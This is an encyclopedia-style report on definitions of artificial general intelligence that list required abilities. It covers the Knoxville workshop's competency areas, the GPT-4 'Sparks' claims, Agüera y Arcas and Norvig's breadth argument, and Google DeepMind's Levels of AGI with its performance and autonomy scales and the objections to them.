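# Definitions of artificial general intelligence that list required abilities

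## What a definition by listed abilities consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities are roughly as broad as a person's, unlike narrow systems that do one job, such as a chess program or a speech recogniser. Researchers agree on roughly this much, but not on how broad the system must be, how good it must be at each thing, or which people to compare it with. This matters in practice because regulation, contracts and investment can all depend on whether AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that people can accept the same evidence about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they start from different definitions.

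The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where it means AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. The term spread from a later suggestion by the AI researcher Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper. In 2001 or 2002, Legg proposed it to Ben Goertzel as the title of a book Goertzel was editing. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that his working title had been "Real AI" and concedes that "general" is an awkward word, since any real system will solve some kinds of problem better than others.

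If no system is good at everything, someone has to decide which abilities count. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object that this doesn't specify which tasks or which people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and not a basis for a theory. It reasons that people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, that there is no standard set of tasks, and that there is no agreed way to add abilities together.

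This criticism seems right about the bare phrase. It is weaker against a definition that states the tasks, the people and the method of adding up. Those choices may still be arbitrary, but other researchers can see and dispute them.

A definition of this kind is an enumerated definition: its author names the categories of ability that a system must have and states how well the system must do in them. A complete one has five parts:

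- a list of categories;
- a comparison group, meaning the people whose performance sets the bar;
- a threshold, meaning the level a system must reach in a category;
- weights and an aggregation rule, which turn the category results into one score or verdict;
- an account of what evidence counts as a pass.

Published proposals often leave one or more of these parts unsettled, and much of the argument about those proposals is over the unsettled parts.

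### The five parts

The list of categories comes first because everything else in the definition depends on it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) list ten categories, including mathematical ability, working memory, visual processing and speed, and divide each into narrower abilities that a tester can check. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also list ten categories, but they leave out speed and would measure it separately, because response time depends partly on hardware and network connections. A slow but accurate system would therefore lose marks for speed only under the first definition.

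The choice of comparison group can change whether a system counts as having an ability. Most adults cannot write a computer program, so a system that writes a mediocre one outperforms the median adult but not the median programmer. Morris and colleagues deal with this by comparing a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so for English writing they use adults who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues call for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Hendrycks and colleagues use the well-educated adult, and they specify that the standard is what one such person can often do, not the pooled knowledge of all educated people. This distinction matters for language models, which have read far more than any person could.

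The threshold then sets how well a system must perform relative to that group. Morris and colleagues use percentiles. A system that reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults is "Competent", and one that reaches the 90th is "Expert". Hendrycks and colleagues instead specify tasks for each ability, and a system earns credit for the ability by solving them. A percentile has no meaning apart from its comparison group, so a claim like "better than 90% of people" is not very informative. In translation, matching the median professional may well be harder than reaching the 90th percentile of all adults. Burnell and colleagues note that requiring a system to beat the best person in the sample would be a stronger test than requiring the 99th percentile, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

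Once each category has a result, the author has to combine them. A category's weight is the share of the total it contributes, and the aggregation rule is the method of combination, such as taking an average or requiring a pass in every category. Averages permit compensation, meaning that a high score in one category makes up for a low score in another. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten categories 10% of a total, the AGI Score, and reserve the word AGI for a score of 100%. Their weights therefore cannot affect which systems count as AGI, since the same systems would get full marks under any set of positive weights. The weights do affect the score people quote for a system below 100%, and so how close to AGI it appears.

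Morris and colleagues use a different rule, which requires a system to reach the threshold on "most" cognitive tasks, so it may be weak on the rest. Burnell and colleagues propose a cognitive profile instead of a total. The profile reports the category results side by side so that readers can see where a system is strong or weak.

The last part, evidence, gets too little attention. Two laboratories that agree on the categories, the people, the threshold and the arithmetic can still disagree about whether a system has passed, for example because one of them tested it on questions from its training data or let it use a search engine. Burnell and colleagues say that testers should keep the tasks private, an independent third party should audit both tasks and results, and the human sample should do the same tasks under the same instructions with the same access to tools. They would also test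 a system together with its built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues specifies tasks rather than a fixed dataset. Anyone can check by hand whether a system solves them, and testers may also use the best evaluations available at the time. The definition therefore remains usable when a particular test leaks or becomes too easy. However, two honest testers who choose different questions may give the same system different scores.

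### A worked example

Two imaginary systems each receive a score out of 100 in three categories. System A scores 95, 95 and 20, and System B scores 70, 70 and 70. Both average 70, so an author who reports only the average would call them equal.

| Rule | System A (95, 95, 20) | System B (70, 70, 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 70 | passes | passes |
| At least 60 in every category | fails | passes |
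| At least 90 in most categories | passes | fails |

Each row applies a different rule to the same systems. Under the "every category" rule, high scores can't make up for a low one, so A fails because of its 20. That score has no effect under the "most categories" rule, and B fails because it doesn't excel in any category.

Unequal weights can also separate the two systems, even when the scores are averaged. If the third category has weight *w* and the other two share the remainder, A's total is 95(1 − *w*) + 20*w*, or 95 − 75*w*, while B's total is always 70. The two are level when *w* is one third. A scores 57.5 if the third category counts for half and 87.5 if it counts for a tenth. So an author who thinks the third ability is fundamental will rank A and B in the opposite order from one who thinks it is marginal, even with identical test results.

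Researchers call A's profile jagged because its scores are very high in some categories and very low in others. Whether that should disqualify A depends on how the abilities work together. If the third category is an ability like long-term memory, which many ordinary jobs draw on constantly, A's weakness there will hold it back even in work that mostly calls for its strengths. Burnell and colleagues similarly suggest that a system with a significant weakness in even one of their categories will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. If most work never uses the third category, A may be by far the more useful system. Deciding between these cases requires a claim about what the abilities are for, in addition to the scores.

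### Definitions that do not use a list

Some well-known definitions of AGI do not list abilities. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines AGI by its economic effect, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has a vague comparison group ("humans") and an aggregation rule ("most"), but it counts kinds of work rather than abilities. It is attractive because many people's hopes and worries about AGI concern work. However, a system's effect on work is only loosely linked to its abilities. Aguilera Briones observes that a system can displace a worker because it is cheap and easy to scale, without matching the worker's mind, and that a system can match people at things for which no labour market exists. Morris and colleagues add that a test of economic value seems to require putting the system to work, and a capable system may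 go unused for legal or social reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise state that their ability score does not directly predict automation. OpenAI now relies on its definition less visibly. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps AGI in the company's mission but does not repeat the charter's wording.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) poses a deeper challenge to lists by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The measure covers a range of tasks and accounts for what the system knew at the outset, how much experience it needed, and how much the tasks differ from anything it was prepared for. Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor measure because a developer can reach almost any level of it by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. When a person plays chess well, we can infer a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing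 chess, but we can't infer the same of a chess program. Chollet concludes that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range.

If that is correct, making a list of skills longer does not help. One reply is to put learning on the list, as Burnell and colleagues do, and to test it with material the system has not met. This is reasonable, but learning is then only one of ten categories, and if the scores are averaged, a system could be poor at it and still score well. Chollet's position is also open to question. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the sprawling everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

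The oldest alternative is a single behavioural test, Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge may raise any subject, so the test can be broad, but the abilities it examines depend on what the judge happens to ask. Chollet objects that the test leaves the problem of defining intelligence to unreliable judges who have no clear definition of their own, and he notes that Turing meant the game largely as a device in a philosophical argument. Morris and colleagues observe that such tests often show how easy people are to fool, and that language models had already passed some versions by 2023. Even a correct verdict would provide little information, because a failure does not show whether memory, reasoning or an odd turn of phrase gave the machine away.

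Some authors call a definition by listed abilities a "capability ontology", where an ontology is a scheme of categories and the relations between them. Morris and colleagues call their own framework, Levels of AGI, an "ontology", and so does *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI systems. Aguilera Briones uses "capability ontology" more narrowly. He sorts definitions by what each one counts as an achievement, so he gives Levels of AGI as the example of a capability ontology and places the ten categories of Hendrycks and colleagues in a separate family of "psychometric" definitions. This report uses the wider sense, which covers both, along with any other definition that says which abilities a system needs and how good it must be at them.

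## Early lists of competencies and the claim that GPT-4 met one

AGI researchers were listing required abilities well before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In October 2009 a group of them met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to plan a route to human-level AI. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) set out the results in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. Their main complaint was that the field had no common framework for comparing its work. For instance, nearly every project that gave its system a body had done so in its own way, which other groups usually couldn't reproduce.

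### The workshop's list

The list has fourteen areas. Seven are familiar from psychology textbooks: perception, attention, memory, learning, reasoning, planning and quantitative skill. Four concern minds and feelings: communication, social interaction, emotion, and modelling oneself and others. The other three are motivation, building and creation, and actuation, which covers moving about and using tools. Each area has subareas, some of them surprising, such as smell and taste under perception, and altruism and the ability to put off a reward under motivation.

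Adams and colleagues borrowed two lists from the AI researchers Laird and Wray. One gives twelve requirements for the design of a general system, such as being able to take on new tasks without reprogramming. The other gives eight characteristics of the systems, tasks and surroundings that would test it. The group also drew on two psychological theories of child development. Jean Piaget described stages that run from an infant's sensory and motor skills to an adolescent's abstract reasoning, while Lev Vygotsky stressed what children learn from other people and from cultural tools such as books. The group used the two theories as the axes of a map on which it could place possible tests.

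The fourteen areas do not come from either theory, however. The group explored them at the workshop and called the result an "intuitive approach", because no list from cognitive science was close to complete. They recommended that researchers consider many abilities, though not necessarily these fourteen, because researchers who start from a test environment tend to choose tasks that suit it. They also declined to rank the areas, because any order would have favoured one group of researchers. Those in robotics often want perception and movement first, while those who work with logic often want language and inference first.

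### Scenarios in place of one test

The group argued that a task needs a setting, using self-driving cars as an example. Much of the engineering for a race across a desert would be useful in a city, but city driving still required a significant rethink of the tasks. They therefore proposed scenarios, each combining a set of tasks with an environment and assumptions about how the system interacts with it. Their seven scenarios include learning video games that the developers have never seen, attending preschool as a robot or a virtual agent, and working through the grade-school reading curriculum.

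The most memorable is the Wozniak test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot has to knock, explain why it is there, find the kitchen and the equipment, and make coffee to the householder's taste. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. A special-purpose program might handle any one of these steps, but the hard part is coordinating them in a house that the programmers know nothing about. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old with a week's practice could do it in most homes.

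Testers then use the list of areas to choose tasks within each scenario. To test memory, they might ask a preschool robot what happened when it received an unusually large or small reward. In a task on modelling other minds, Ben moves a ball from one box to another while Sam is out of the room, and the system has to say where Sam will think the ball is. Ideally the tasks in a scenario would cover all fourteen areas, each with its own measure of performance.

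A single test would give much less detail. Adams and Banavar (2016) later made this criticism of Turing's imitation game in *I-athlon*, since the game concentrates on language and is poor at measuring gradual progress. With a long list of tasks, however, a developer could write a separate program for each one and add a simple controller to choose among them, a problem the 2012 paper calls the "big switch statement". The group responded by using broad families of tasks and including many that require learning, which makes the trick harder but still possible.

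They suggested a rough way to read the results. If a system did well on tasks covering 25% of the areas, in several scenarios, its makers could claim interesting progress. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% its makers would be "almost there".

This is an unweighted count, so a system that covered thirteen of the fourteen areas would count as 93% of the way to AGI even if the missing area was learning or memory. That is only a limited objection, since the group said that their list was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI and gave no precise measure of progress. The list was a tool for planning research. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, likewise read it as an attempt at a shared vocabulary, but they add that even a "pragmatic" goal assumes that human-level AI is worth building.

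### "Sparks" in GPT-4

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, an evaluation of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) quotes their judgement that the model was "a significant step towards AGI". Their evidence was that it could solve new and difficult problems in fields including mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology.

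The verdict's terms, "sparks" and "a step towards", set no threshold, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against them. They are also much weaker than a claim that GPT-4 was AGI. The paper's abstract mentions work still to be done on more complete versions of AGI and the possibility that this will require something beyond predicting the next word, which is how language models produce text.

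Critics focused on how the team gathered its evidence. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, pointed out that the paper's introduction calls its approach subjective and informal. He thought companies were using the research-paper format for publicity. A LessWrong forum commentary, *Microsoft Research Paper Claims Sparks of Artificial*, describes the method as largely looking at tasks GPT-4 did well on. The commentator was unimpressed by one early example, a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, because the proof appears many times in the training data and the model only had to turn it into verse.

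Informal probing is useful because a new kind of system may have abilities that no existing test covers, and a tester who invents questions on the spot can avoid those the model has already seen. But the prime-number example shows that an unusual request may still contain a familiar problem. Readers also can't work out a success rate from a collection of successes without knowing how the testers chose the questions and how many others the model got wrong.

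Bubeck told a reporter that, of the things he had expected GPT-4 to be unable to do, it was "certainly able to do many of them — if not most of ...". This is evidence that the model surprised a well-informed researcher. It is much weaker evidence about how the model compares with people, because Bubeck was comparing it with his own expectations, which depended partly on how bad earlier models had been.

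Other researchers could not easily check the results either. Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview with Bubeck, makes clear that the team examined GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. UNAM's *Microsoft Says New A.I. Shows Signs of Human Reasoning*, a Spanish-language summary of the press coverage, adds that the version in the paper was earlier than the one OpenAI released. Researchers who typed the same questions into the public GPT-4 were therefore testing a different version. If the answers differed, they could not tell whether the original result had been a fluke or the model had changed.

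Even perfect records would not have settled the argument, because settling it requires some account of what general intelligence includes. Aguilera Briones treats the argument as one in which people agree on the evidence but not on the definition.

### The psychologists' list of 1994

One short and well-known account appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994. Gottfredson, in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, reprints it with a history of how it came about. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things:

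- reasoning;
- planning;
- solving problems;
- thinking abstractly;
- comprehending complex ideas;
- learning quickly;
- learning from experience.

Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist at the University of Delaware, drafted the statement during the public controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and social class in America. She invited 131 academics to sign it but did not let them revise it. A hundred replied in time, and 52 signed. Of the 48 who declined, only seven did so because they thought it did not represent mainstream opinion, though four people disputed the idea of general intelligence. The definition was one of 25 points, most of them about IQ tests and differences between people. The signatories also held that genes might contribute to differences in average IQ between racial groups, a view that mainstream scientists now reject.

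The list works well enough as a description of intelligence for newspaper readers, but it was never meant to be a checklist. The phrase "among other things" leaves it open-ended, and it has no thresholds or weights. The signatories didn't need any because they thought intelligence was already measured well by IQ tests, which come with scores for the human population. Without those tests, there is no way to tell a pass from a fail using the list.

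The definition provides no way to judge how close a language model is to general intelligence if it has every ability on the list except planning and learning from experience. By a simple count, the model has five of the seven abilities and is most of the way there. But if those five are useful only when combined with planning and learning from experience, it has made very little progress.

Having several abilities is better evidence of general intelligence in people than in machines. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities a person has. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a tester who has seen someone reason and solve problems can make a reasonable guess about that person's untested abilities. In Columbia Engineering's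 *What's AGI and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical*, Noah Smith of the University of Washington objects to people applying such notions about humans too easily to machines.

The objection can be partly tested. Krakauer assembled test results for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. For eight tests with enough overlap, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82. These results give only limited support for inferring the rest of a model's abilities from some of them, because the models are not a random sample. Newer models do better than older ones at nearly everything, and they learn from much the same text, so the correlations would be high even without a shared underlying ability. The dataset is also small, and the eight tests mostly cover knowledge, mathematics, code and short reasoning problems, so they don't measure whether a model that does well on them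 will also remember what happened last week.

The inference was wrong for GPT-4. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave it a total of 27% on their ten-domain list, with 8 of the 10 available points for knowledge and none for reasoning or for storing new memories. The exact total depends on their weights and tests, but a model that scores zero for storing memories is unlikely to meet any list that requires learning from experience.

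### Five kinds of breadth

In October 2023, the AI researchers Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the much stronger claim, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that models such as ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They too had a list, but it was of five ways a system can be broad.

| Kind of breadth | Their case that the models had it | What it leaves open |
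|---|---|---|
| Topics | Training text covers any subject people have written about online | How often the answers are right |
| Tasks | Models summarise, translate, explain, write stories and do customer service | How well, and compared with whom |
| Modalities | Models handle text and images, and some handle sound, video or robot controls | Whether any one model handles them all |
| Languages | Large models converse in dozens of languages | How good they are where training text is scarce |
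| Instructability | Models pick up a new task from a description or a few examples | Whether they retain it afterwards |

Training on a great deal of internet text gives a language model a large head start on this list. The model learns topics and languages almost automatically, and the text also contains examples of many of the tasks, because people do them in writing. Text doesn't help in the same way with operating a coffee-making robot or remembering an event from a month ago. More text can help a model describe both, but it doesn't give the model a body or a record of its own past.

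Breadth is also easier to satisfy because it sets no minimum performance on any task. A model that speaks forty languages badly is still broad in languages. Adding a task can only increase its breadth, and failing at another doesn't reduce it. A list of mental abilities is harder to satisfy, since a system with no long-term memory doesn't meet that entry whatever else it can do.

A further problem with the entry for modalities is that it combines the abilities of different systems, while a definition of AGI is normally about what one system can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig write that "some" systems process audio and video, that "some" connect to robots, and that such models could handle any sense or movement "in principle".

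Their main claim about performance also favours language models. They say that the models can competently perform nearly any information task that people can do, that can be posed and answered in ordinary language, and that has measurable results. The language condition excludes most of what a language model would find difficult, including the Wozniak test. They acknowledge that manual labour remained a major challenge for AI.

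They acknowledged that the models also invented citations, made simple arithmetic mistakes and could pass professional exams without being qualified to practise. They saw these as flaws in a general intelligence, not reasons to deny that it is one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that calling the achieved parts "the most important" ranks arithmetic and factual accuracy below translation and writing code, and that the essay doesn't explain why. The essay also describes general intelligence as a "multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition", which seems inconsistent with its title.

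Marcus (2023) replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placing the essay in a long line of premature announcements. He has argued that AGI will need machinery for manipulating symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject such requirements. They argue that if a system passes a well-made test, it shouldn't matter how its makers built it, and that if the test is inadequate, critics should improve it. That rule seems fair, but it requires a test that a system could fail, and the five kinds of breadth do not specify one.

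Their best argument is the contrast with narrow AI. Earlier systems did the jobs their engineers had prepared them for, while a language model will attempt a task its designers never thought of, given a description of it. A definition that ignored this change would be incomplete. If "general" only means "not narrow", their conclusion follows. Johnson reports that four academics at UC San Diego have since defended a similar conclusion in *Nature*.

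Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite being slow and unreliable. ENIAC could follow instructions that loop and branch, so with enough time and memory it could do the same calculations as a faster machine. Its shortcomings were mostly a matter of degree, as were some of those of the 2023 models, such as their error rate in arithmetic. Forgetting everything between conversations does not seem to be a matter of degree, because running the same model for longer would not have fixed it.

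## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In November 2023, a month after Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared that AGI was already here, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published Levels of AGI, a framework that put the same language models on the lowest of its five levels for AI systems. They agreed that a general system has to be broad, but they measured performance as well as breadth because they thought that a model that attempts mathematics and code without being reliably correct is not yet good enough. The International Conference on Machine Learning published the paper in 2024.

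### The six principles

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions, from Turing's imitation game to the essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it.
2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive abilities, but not physical ones. Metacognitive abilities concern a system's own thinking and learning, such as knowing when to ask for help.
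4. Judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if they are harder to score.
6. Describe the path to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

The definition does not require consciousness because it considers only what a system can do. The philosopher John Searle reserved the term "strong AI" for machines that really understand, but researchers have no agreed way to test for that. The definition also does not require physical tasks, so it leaves out the Wozniak coffee test. Morris and colleagues concede that a system might need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge about the world. A body would then be a means of reaching AGI, but the definition still would not require one.

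Because the levels describe a path, they can also include rival definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues compare them to the standard scale for self-driving cars, which lets regulators and companies discuss partial automation. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at the first level, Emerging. The second level, Competent, includes Legg's idea and a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, for a system that could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. They put OpenAI's definition at the fourth level, Virtuoso. Some people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore have different levels in mind.

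### The matrix

The framework is a table with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. The table below is a shortened version with the original examples.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
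| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
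| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | Not yet achieved; this would be artificial superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues call these placements approximate. In a later version of the paper they renamed Level 4 "Exceptional".

The comparison group changes from unskilled people at Level 1 to skilled adults at Levels 2 to 4, and then to everyone at Level 5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd defends the comparison with skilled people by arguing that employers don't fill most jobs with people chosen at random. Because the comparison group changes after Level 1, that level covers a very wide range of ability. A system that programs slightly better than someone who has never written code is Emerging at programming, and so is one at the 49th percentile of programmers, so a model could improve enormously without changing level.

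The choice of comparison group is also easy to overlook. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. However, the Expert level requires matching the 90th percentile of people who have the skill, and most people draw badly. A comparison with illustrators might have produced a lower rating.

"Levels of AGI" adds that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that get the best results from it. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's principle of judging potential. If a skilled user can get Expert-level pictures from the system, it has the potential to produce them. But if testers want to know what ordinary users will get, they have to test it with ordinary users. A definition could use either standard, but it needs to specify which.

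### What makes a system general

Morris and colleagues count a system as general if it can do a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". They single out learning because developers can't prepare a system for every possible use. They also want tests of whether a system can model what people think and want, and whether it knows when to ask for help, which requires it to predict how well it will do.

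Morris and colleagues describe what a good benchmark, or standard set of tests, would contain, but they do not supply the tasks. It would cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity. Testers could use psychological tests designed for people, but only after checking that they measure something useful in a machine. Some tasks would be open-ended or interactive and might need human judges. Since nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark", with an agreed procedure for adding tasks.

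The DeepMind researchers also "hesitate to specify the number or percentage of tasks" that a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. However, their general rule requires only "most" tasks, and they say that passing a majority of the benchmark would be enough in practice. They add that testers can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. These statements suggest quite different rules, ranging from passing a majority of tasks to passing every task that people can typically do.

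The same system can be rated at different levels depending on how many tasks it must pass. Suppose it reaches the 95th percentile of skilled adults on six of ten tasks, the 60th on three and the 30th on one. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI, because six tasks are enough. If it must pass 90% of the tasks, it is a Competent AGI, because it reaches at least the 50th percentile on nine. If it must pass all ten, the one weak result makes it an Emerging AGI.

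The result also depends on how the testers divide up the tasks. If they split the system's weakest task into five, and the system is equally poor at all five, it reaches the 95th percentile on only six of fourteen tasks and is no longer an Expert AGI, even under the "more than half" rule. The missing task list and pass mark therefore have to be settled together.

Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities, such as learning, "key prerequisites" for generality, but they later leave open whether a system must always pass metacognitive tasks. Unless those tasks are compulsory, a system that can't learn could still qualify under a simple majority rule, as it could under the Knoxville workshop's count of areas.

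### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a second scale, which describes how people and an AI system divide the work. OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Systems likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor steps | Using a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
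| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | A fully autonomous personal assistant | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

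A more capable system makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but its owners can still choose a lower level. Even if fully self-driving cars were widely available, people learning to drive would need to do so without automation, and some people would drive themselves for fun. Morris and colleagues argue that risk depends on this choice as well as on ability. For instance, they associate over-trust with the Consultant level and mass job losses with the Expert level.

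Aguilera Briones rates the framework highly for stating exactly what role autonomy plays. Separating autonomy from performance works well when autonomy means permission to act alone, since withdrawing permission doesn't make a system less capable. It works less well when autonomy means the ability to keep working without help. A system that loses track of a project after two days has failed at something people can do, and changing its permissions wouldn't fix that. Performance tests should therefore include long projects, whatever the system's autonomy level.

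### Why the first chatbots came out as "Emerging"

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that leading language models, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2, were Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code. At most tasks, including mathematics and those requiring factual accuracy, the models were only Emerging. Since the overall rating depends on the level reached at most tasks, the models were Emerging AGI. The published table adds Gemini, which Google announced that December. Morris (2024) says in *Levels of AGI*, a summary of the work, that such models were even Expert at some narrow tasks.

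Morris and colleagues based these ratings on informed judgement, without giving the models and a sample of skilled adults the same tasks. The broad conclusion was still plausible, given the errors that even Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged. But another researcher could not have recalculated the rating or worked out how much a model had to improve to reach Level 2. Morris and colleagues suggested that developers publish each model's mixture of levels, which would have given users more information than the single label.

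Todd notes that the 2025 update of the paper still rates AI as Emerging rather than Competent. By then, DeepMind was using the levels to plan its safety research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on preparing for Level 4 systems and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later work. Planners can use a level without a finished test because they only need to imagine a system's abilities, not to certify them.

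### Objections and replies

Percentiles of skilled adults are rarely available. To show that a model is at the 90th percentile in translation, testers have to find a representative group of translators and give them the same work under comparable conditions. For a task like learning something new, it isn't obvious who the skilled adults would be, since every adult can learn. A reader of Todd's essay commented that what people can do also varies enormously with their tools and time. A mathematician with pencil and paper can do much more than one without. Morris and colleagues leave open which tools people should have in the comparison, saying that the answer may depend on the task. In driving, for example, they think it may be fairer to compare an AI with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology.

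Existing exams are not an easy substitute, even though many have recorded human scores. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a machine with a good exam score may not be able to do what a person with the same score can do, partly because it may be repeating its training data. Morris and colleagues share this concern, which is one reason they prefer realistic tasks, but human percentiles are hardest to find for those tasks.

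The same article points out that the paper does not specify the tasks, or how many of them a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow. Morris replied to Scientific American that finding the right tasks for comparing people and machines is "an active area of research". The paper's other reason for waiting is that many organisations and disciplines should help choose the tasks. Waiting was reasonable in 2023, but it left nobody able to show that a system had reached Competent AGI. In 2026, DeepMind published a list of ten cognitive faculties in an attempt to supply the missing categories.

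Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents*, they object that Morris and colleagues classify systems only as narrow or general. A system at the top of their scale can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks. Five levels would help to describe a system that handles many kinds of work but still has large gaps. Testers would still need a task list, because they can't say how much of the range a system covers until they know which tasks are in the range.

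Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a more basic objection in Scientific American. She says there is no such thing as general intelligence, because different problems call for different abilities that can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. The framework can accommodate this objection because it counts the tasks a system does well, whether or not one underlying ability explains them all. If the conflicts also apply to machines, though, the higher levels may be very hard for a single system to reach.

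All eight authors also had a conflict of interest, because they worked at Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems in the table. The company has a commercial interest in when people think AGI has arrived and who they think built it. Aguilera Briones notes that the choice of benchmarks, the certification of results and future revisions remain tied to the laboratory, with no set procedure for changing the levels. The original ratings do not look self-serving, though, since Google's chatbots received the lowest AI level.

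Legg, one of the eight, and two colleagues introduce the DeepMind Institute's work on its website with the words "As we near AGI". In September 2026 he rejected claims by OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a *Financial Times* report, Legg doubted that the model met even OpenAI's definition. He may well be right, but he competes with OpenAI, and a published test that outsiders could run would be better evidence than his opinion.

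### Later changes: minimal AGI and the capability floor

Legg has also begun to use a simpler scale. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and superintelligence would come after that. Minimal AGI differs from Competent AGI, which has to match the median skilled adult across most cognitive tasks, and these may include specialised ones. A minimal AGI would not have to write software or translate contracts, because most people never do.

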